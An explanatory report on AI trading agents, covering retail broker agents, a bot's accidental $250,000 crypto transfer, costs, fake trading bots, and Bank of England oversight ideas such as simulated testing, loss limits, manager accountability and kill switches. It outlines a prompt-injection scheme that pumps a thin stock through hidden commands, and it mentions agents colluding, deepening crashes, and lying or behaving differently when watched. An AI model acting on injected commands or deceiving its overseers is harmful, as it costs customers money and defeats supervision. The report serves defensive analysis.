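The 2025 guidance reminds firms of existing duties and deals mainly with AI that they use themselves. This description fits an agent that a broker offers in its own app quite well. A broker's duties are much less clear when a customer uses their own copy of Claude, which the broker can't inspect or change.

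### The tip that became $250,000

An agent can misunderstand an order given in plain language. "Sell half my Ford and put it in Tesla" could mean half of the shares or half of the original investment. An agent that guesses wrong can complete both trades before the owner sees an alert.

An agent can also understand its task and still carry it out wrongly. An OpenAI employee built a bot called Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", Finder reports. A few days later, on February 22, 2026, the bot tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on the social network X but sent everything it had, worth about $250,000.

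Finder takes the amount from the bot's own post on X. A language model's account of its own actions is sometimes wrong, so the post is weaker evidence than a transaction record. Cryptocurrency transfers normally appear on a public blockchain, where anyone who knows the sender's address can check them.

The incident does not quite fit Finder's description of the general problem, which is that a system misreads a plain-language instruction. By the bot's own account, the transfer was meant to be small. A clearer instruction about tipping might therefore not have helped, and telling a model to make no mistakes does not give it a way to detect them.

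A limit outside the model, such as wallet software that rejected every payment above $500, would have blocked the transfer even if the bot had the amount wrong. Requiring a person's approval would probably have stopped it too, because someone expecting a small tip would have noticed a payment of $250,000. A separate account would not have saved that money, but it would have limited the owner's losses to the $50,000 deposit and the gains on it.

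Robinhood's agents cannot make this particular mistake because they cannot transfer cryptocurrency. If an agent buys $1,000 of a large company's shares instead of $10, the owner can usually resell them at a small loss. The same sizing error with a rarely traded option could cost much more, since there may be no buyer at a similar price.

### Text that redirects an agent

Someone who wants to steal the money an agent controls can try a prompt injection attack, which hides commands in text the agent will read, such as a news article or a social media post. The model may then follow those commands instead of its owner's. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, describes how such text can lead to unauthorized trades and how a malicious add-on can empty a digital wallet.

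An attacker can profit by getting many Robinhood agents to buy the same thing, though it cannot take an agent's cryptocurrency just by telling the agent to send it away. Suppose the attacker buys shares in a tiny company at $1, then posts articles containing hidden commands to buy the same shares. If 1% of 200,000 agents obey and each spends $200, they will place $400,000 of orders. If only a few thousand dollars' worth of the stock normally trades each day, those orders could raise the price to several dollars, and the attacker could sell its shares to the agents at the higher price.

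A $200 limit on each trade would keep every customer's loss small but would not stop the scheme. Requiring customers to approve each trade would help only if they were suspicious of the article. The broker could more easily notice the attack, because it can see thousands of agents suddenly buying an obscure stock.

Attackers could also use hidden commands to steal private information. An outside agent that can read all of a customer's accounts and send emails could email the account numbers to an attacker, and the separate trading account would not prevent this.

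Mao and colleagues recommend defenses at several points, including separate authorization of payments and checks on where an agent's tools come from. They focus on digital wallets and payment systems, but the advice also makes sense for brokerage accounts, because if the model is the only defense, an attacker needs to get only one command past it.

### Running costs and overtrading

Customers can also lose money without any mistake or attack, because an agent costs money to run. Robinhood made GPT-6 Luna free until the end of 2026 and charges for other models by the amount of text they process. Its executives told Roberts that the cost would be negligible for most transactions.

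That may be true of single trades, but unattended agents can check the market far more often. If each check costs 1 cent, checking every morning costs about $2.50 a year. Checking every minute during normal trading hours costs $3.90 a day, or about $980 a year, which is more than three quarters of the average account.

Data subscriptions are also expensive for small accounts. Robinhood's data apps are free for the first month and then cost $5 to $30 a month. A $10 subscription costs $120 a year, so the owner of a $1,250 account needs an extra return of almost 10% to pay for it, compared with 0.24% for someone with $50,000.

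Robinhood charges no commission on shares, but customers still pay the gap between buying and selling prices, and an agent can keep trading at a pace that would soon tire a person. Suppose this gap costs an account 0.1% each time the agent sells everything and buys something else. Doing this once a month would cost about 1.2% a year, and doing it every trading day would cost about 22%.

The available figures suggest that the agents trade frequently. By the time of Finder's November review, they had traded more than $1.6 billion, over six times what customers held in these accounts in October. The comparison is rough, because the figures have different dates and options trading volume can include the value of the underlying shares. Robinhood earns revenue from trades, so it has a reason not to discourage frequent trading.

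### The case for access

Robinhood argues that agents give ordinary people tools that only hedge funds, banks and specialized trading firms used to have. Its customers can now buy Nasdaq's data on investor sentiment for $10 a month and have a model explain it to them. Foster and Sherman also accept that AI could help people make faster and better-informed decisions.

Tests so far give no good reason to expect these tools to help anyone beat the market, but the tools can still be useful. For example, an agent could warn a customer who works for a chip company that they also have 70% of their savings in chip stocks. A human adviser might charge more for that warning than a small investor would gain from it.

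Agents could also help customers stick to a plan. Suppose a customer wants to keep 80% of $1,000 in a share fund and 20% in cash. If the fund falls 25%, the customer has $600 in shares and $200 in cash, and returning to 80% requires buying another $40 of shares. Many people find this hard to do in a crash, and some sell instead, but an agent can make the purchase automatically.

The discipline comes from the rule, though, and an agent using its own judgment may lack it. Wang's agents, for example, sold shares during the 2020 crash. Ordinary software can follow a fixed rule more cheaply and predictably than a language model. SoFi's Composer, for instance, carries out strategies the customer has reviewed in advance. A language model is most useful for turning a vague wish into a fixed rule, which the customer can read and approve once.

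### Bots that do not exist

Some sellers of AI trading bots have no bot, or one that does not trade as they claim. Mirror Trading International, a South African company, told customers its software would make them money by trading currencies. It took in bitcoin worth more than $1.7 billion from customers, at least 23,000 of them Americans. In 2023 an American court ordered its founder to repay $1.7 billion and pay a penalty of the same size.

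Such schemes can show customers steady gains on a screen and pay early withdrawals with later customers' deposits, so neither the displayed gains nor a successful withdrawal proves that any trading takes place. AI also makes endorsements easier to fake, and FINRA warns brokers about deepfake scams in its latest report, according to Almazora. The promised returns are often a better clue to fraud. A bot that really earned 1% every trading day would turn $1,000 into about $12,000 in a year, and its owner would have little reason to share it with strangers.

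A genuine agent can lose money too, but it trades in an account at a registered broker, which customers can look up in FINRA's free BrokerCheck database. Anyone asked to send cryptocurrency directly to a bot's seller should assume the offer is a fraud.

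## The Bank of England's proposals for overseeing trading agents

The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, has been studying what professional firms and regulators should do when nobody can follow an agent's strategy. It has no finished set of rules, but since 2024 its officials have suggested testing agents in simulated markets, limiting losses, holding managers personally responsible and, most recently, creating a switch that could stop trading across a whole market.

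### Val and Flo

Jonathan Hall, a former trader, sits on the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he discussed "deep trading agents", neural networks that choose and carry out trading strategies themselves. He was describing a possible future, not something he already saw in the market, and gave two imaginary examples.

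Val estimates what an asset is worth and trades when the market price differs from that estimate. Hall worried that Val would be brittle. Researchers had found that a change to a picture of a panda, too small for a person to notice, could make a neural network confidently label it a gibbon. Similarly, a tiny change in prices might turn Val's "buy" into a "strong sell", and a person could hardly tell whether Val had made an error or noticed something real.

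The problem would get worse if programs like Val succeeded. Investors would move their money to them from human traders, and as profits shrank, the programs would need more leverage to keep up their returns. Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize winners among its founders, which almost collapsed in 1998.

Flo predicts what other traders will do. It might learn that it earns the most in unstable markets, which would give it an incentive to make a fall in prices worse. Nobody would notice this on normal days. Hall also expected programs like Flo to collude, and cited an earlier version of the simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji.

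Hall wanted firms to train such programs extensively and test them in simulated markets alongside other agents, under conditions chosen to make the programs fail. The tests should show how a program reacts to a shock and whether the firm would survive it. Firms would have to repeat the tests, because further training can overwrite what a network learned earlier. He also suggested training programs on the regulators' rule book, much as Anthropic trains its models to follow a written constitution, and checking that the programs follow the rules for the rules' own sake and don't just avoid getting caught. Each program would still need loss limits, human monitoring and a kill switch, and its manager would be accountable for what it did.

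He mentioned a safer option that some firms already use. A neural network searches for trading signals, and people then build the useful ones into a simpler program. The firm loses whatever part of the strategy is too complicated to write down, but it can predict what the program will do.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* of April 2025, the committee's first full report on AI, was mainly a plan for monitoring. According to CMS's *BoE*, the report covered AI in banks' and insurers' main financial decisions, AI in markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. That October, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets and would respond if needed (Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

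The Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and pointed to its simulations of herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In March 2026, the Financial Policy Committee had also asked for more work on agents in payments and markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

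In a June 30 speech, *Agents of change*, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that the existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a person to check everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic (Breeden, 2026). Reuters called this a potential shift because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough (Seers, 2026).

Cyberattacks, not trading agents, were still the Bank's most urgent concern about AI, both for Breeden and in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July. Only the last three or so of the 16 pages in the report's chapter on advanced AI cover other risks.

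In November 2026 Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). He had raised all of these worries in his 2024 speech, and the committee's position had changed more than his. On November 19, at Hall's last policy meeting, the committee agreed that firms should test whether agents stay within their objectives and the rules instead of assuming that they do. It also wanted rapid answers on who is liable for an agent's actions, and an assessment of whether system-wide safeguards are adequate (Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026)). But the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, and it announced no new rules for trading agents.

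### How far firms understand and trust their AI

The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance, survey firms about AI every two years. In the 2024 survey, three quarters of the 118 firms used AI, and nearly half of the firms using it had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

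The survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026) had 196 respondents, and 105 of them answered detailed questions about agents. The table gives their answers as reported in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

| What firms let agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Help people make decisions | 80% |
| Act within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except that some actions need approval | 22% |
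| Act with little human involvement at the time | 2% |
| Execute trades, now or within a year | 9% at most |

The 2% amounts to only about two firms. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times article, adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

Firms know much less about the AI they buy. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms consider highly important. Only 24% of firms said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on their assurances. Almost all the firms that answered the detailed questions had a written AI policy, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews.

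The firms reported these figures themselves, and a count of firms does not show how much money their agents control. The figures also cover only AI agents, so they may leave out many older trading algorithms that already place orders without human approval.

### Three strategies with the same record

Suppose a fund has £100 million and a neural network that has made an average of £1 million a month for three years. Nobody knows why it works. There are at least three possibilities:

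- The strategy is sound, because the network has found a real mistake in prices.
- The strategy is crash-prone. It gains £1 million in most months but has a 1 in 50 chance each month of losing £60 million. On average it loses £220,000 a month, yet there is a 48% chance that three years pass without a crash.
- The strategy is destabilizing. Like Flo, it sells when prices are falling, pushes them down further and buys back more cheaply.

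The profits alone cannot tell the owner which one it is. Four forms of oversight could help, and each can miss something important.

| Form of oversight | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining each trade | Reliance on faulty or irrelevant data | What the network will do in new conditions |
| Approving each trade | An order of the wrong size or for the wrong company | A dangerous series of normal-looking orders |
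| Limiting losses | A runaway loss, whatever the cause | A strategy that profits by harming others |
| Naming a responsible manager | Careless testing and missing limits | A crash caused jointly by many careful firms |

### Explaining each trade

Shapley values, one of the methods Hall mentions, divide a network's forecast among its inputs. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the forecast. The two networks below each forecast a share's return from two inputs, whether its price has just fallen and whether trading is heavy.

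| Situation | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| Price fall only | +0.4% | −0.1% |
| Heavy trading only | +0.2% | −0.3% |
| Both | +0.6% | +0.6% |

If the price has fallen in heavy trading, both networks forecast a gain of 0.6% and buy. For both, the explanation method attributes 0.4 points of the forecast to the price fall and 0.2 to the heavy trading. For Network B, the 0.4 is an average, because the price fall changes the forecast by −0.1 points when the method adds it first and by +0.9 when it adds it second. But if the price falls again the next day in light trading, Network A will buy and Network B will sell.

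An inspector can check a network with two yes-or-no inputs by trying all four combinations, but 100 such inputs have more than a million trillion trillion combinations. Hall said more generally that one simple explanation can fit several networks that behave differently, so a manager needs to know more about a network than its explanation.

Explanations can still expose crude faults, such as a forecast that depends mainly on a broken data feed. But running the network through a simulated crash would be a more useful test of the fund's strategy. It might show that the strategy would destabilize the market by selling heavily as prices fall, or that it would lose most of the fund's money. The test works only if the simulated crash resembles the real one and the program behaves normally when tested. Breeden doubts that AI models always do. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, she compared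 them to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching.

### Approving each trade

If the fund's network places 2,000 orders a day and a person takes 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all would take two people more than eight hours each. Many prices would have moved before they approved the orders. This supports Breeden's view that having a human in the loop for every action is unrealistic, at least for fast strategies.

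Hiring more people to review orders would not solve the problem, because they wouldn't understand the strategy either. They could stop an order for 1 million shares that should have been for 1,000. But an order from the crash-prone strategy looks like any other, and a sale in a falling market looks like sensible caution. If the strategy is sound and reviewers who can't tell good orders from bad reject a fifth of them, the fund loses about a fifth of its profit, while approving every order would only delay the trades.

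Approval makes more sense for rare decisions that greatly change the risk, such as raising leverage or entering a new market. Even without knowing why the network produced that decision, a person can judge whether the fund could survive the worst result. The 22% of firms whose agents need approval only for certain actions use this kind of arrangement.

### Limiting what the system can lose

Limits reduce losses even when nobody understands the strategy, and the capital threshold that Knight lacked would have done the same. If the fund cuts every position to a sixth of its size, it loses £10 million in a crash instead of £60 million, but it also makes only about £167,000 in a good month. The limit doesn't make a losing strategy profitable, but it lets the fund survive long enough to find out whether its strategy makes money.

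A stop-loss is less reliable, because prices can jump past it. It can also force the sale of a good position just before a recovery, as happened to K1 in 2018. Stop-losses can harm other traders too. If 50 funds each hold £200 million of the same shares and have similar stop-losses, a moderate fall could trigger £10 billion of sales. Hall warned that similar stop-loss rules can make traders act alike even if their models differ. Position limits avoid this problem as long as they block new purchases rather than force sales.

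The destabilizing strategy would not trigger a loss limit, because it makes money while prices collapse. Smaller positions would reduce the damage, but the firm has no financial reason to choose them. A regulator therefore also has to look at how a program affects prices and when it makes its profits. Large profits on turbulent days are a reason to investigate, although a program that buys bargains in a crash would earn them too.

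### Holding a named manager responsible

Britain already makes senior managers in finance personally responsible for parts of their firm. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, a regulator can punish the manager, but it must show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

Naming a manager gives that person a strong reason to look for flaws in the network, though it does not reveal them. The manager's pay may otherwise reward not looking. Over three years without a crash, the crash-prone strategy earns £36 million. A manager with a 10% bonus would collect £3.6 million, while the investors would bear the £60 million loss when a crash came.

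Responsibility is weaker when many people share it. In the 2024 survey, 84% of firms had someone accountable for their AI, but most divided the responsibility among three or more people or bodies (Lewis Silkin, 2024). After a failure, the head of trading could blame the team that approved the model, and that team could blame the supplier.

Hall argues that a manager who uses a highly complex network has chosen it over a simpler model, and so is responsible for any harm caused by the difference between the two. This would correct an incentive in the Singapore judgment on Quoine, under which a firm may be better off not knowing what its program has learned.

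A fair rule would judge the tests and limits a manager chose, whatever the outcome. Suppose the fund's manager tests the network in 10,000 simulated crashes, and it then fails in a real one that resembles none of them. It would be unfair to punish the manager for not predicting that particular failure, but the manager could foresee that the network might fail in some way and could limit how much a failure would cost. The existing standard of reasonable steps allows managers to be judged on these choices, whereas a rule that punished every large loss would also discourage them from using sound strategies.

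Some responsibility may move to the companies that build agents. The FCA set out its expectations for them in November 2026, and technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents make investment decisions for consumers (Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026)). Regulating them would help where a manager cannot inspect a supplier's model.

Even strict personal responsibility does not cover every crash. If 50 managers each run a well-tested agent within sensible limits and all the agents sell on the same day, the market may crash although no manager did anything wrong. The Financial Policy Committee noted in November that actions that are individually intended can together destabilize a market.

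### Stopping many agents at once

Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as something to study and did not say who would operate such a switch or what would trigger it.

The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks, to learn which features of an AI agent's design cause herding. In their Project Logos, AI agents act as portfolio managers in simulated markets (Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026)). Breeden said such work could also explore whether public goals, such as a stable market, could be built into agents' objectives.

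A switch that turned off every AI agent could make a crash worse, because it would remove buyers as well as sellers. Suppose that in a falling market, people want to sell £60 million of shares and buy £30 million, faulty agents want to sell £40 million, and other agents want to buy £50 million. Sell orders exceed buy orders by £20 million, and turning off every agent would widen that gap to £30 million.

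| Action | Selling | Buying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £100 million | £80 million | £20 million too much selling |
| Stop all agents | £60 million | £30 million | £30 million too much selling |
| Stop only the faulty agents | £60 million | £80 million | £20 million too much buying |

Stopping only the faulty agents works best, but somebody has to identify them within minutes or even seconds. The Financial Policy Committee wants it to be possible to trace which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. Such records would make it possible to stop a particular agent or all copies of one model, but they would not show whether an agent that is selling has made a mistake or is reacting sensibly to bad news.

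An abrupt stop can also leave an agent halfway through a plan. For example, an agent that has bought shares but not yet sold futures to hedge them would bear the full risk of the shares. If it had borrowed to buy them, its broker might have to liquidate the position once trading resumed.

Briefly pausing all trading is probably safer than shutting off only the AI agents. A full pause treats buyers and sellers alike and gives people time to find the faulty programs and cancel their orders. When trading resumes, an exchange could limit how fast agents send orders, so that those willing to buy could still do so. The case against shutting off only the agents will become stronger if they come to do most of the trading, because hardly any market would be left without them.

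### Moving the trades elsewhere

Strict British rules might lead a firm to run the same agent from New York or Singapore. British investors could still suffer if it caused a crash, since falling prices spread between markets. The risk of relocation depends on what the agent trades. A London exchange can impose its rules on everyone who trades there, wherever their computers are. Rules are much harder to impose on currency trading, because dealers around the world trade directly with one another.

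Most firms at the Bank's industry discussions did not yet see a need for detailed rules on AI, according to a Bank letter reposted by RegAlert. This is unsurprising, since they would have to pay for such rules. But few of them let agents trade, so rules made now would disrupt little existing business. Breeden wants central banks to cooperate before a crisis. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance officials, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI use, including testing and management oversight, but it cannot make them law.

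The European Union has the most detailed requirements for trading programs. Its markets regulator, ESMA, expects algorithms to be explainable, but a firm could satisfy this with an explanation as incomplete as the one for Networks A and B. The EU's AI Act counts credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI but does not list trading as one.

American rules depend more on limits, which do not require anyone to understand the strategy. The Market Access Rule also requires a broker's chief executive to sign a certificate, which resembles the British approach to responsibility. American regulators mostly apply existing duties to AI. If 50 agents that each complied with these rules sold at the same moment, circuit breakers would still be the main protection in American share markets.
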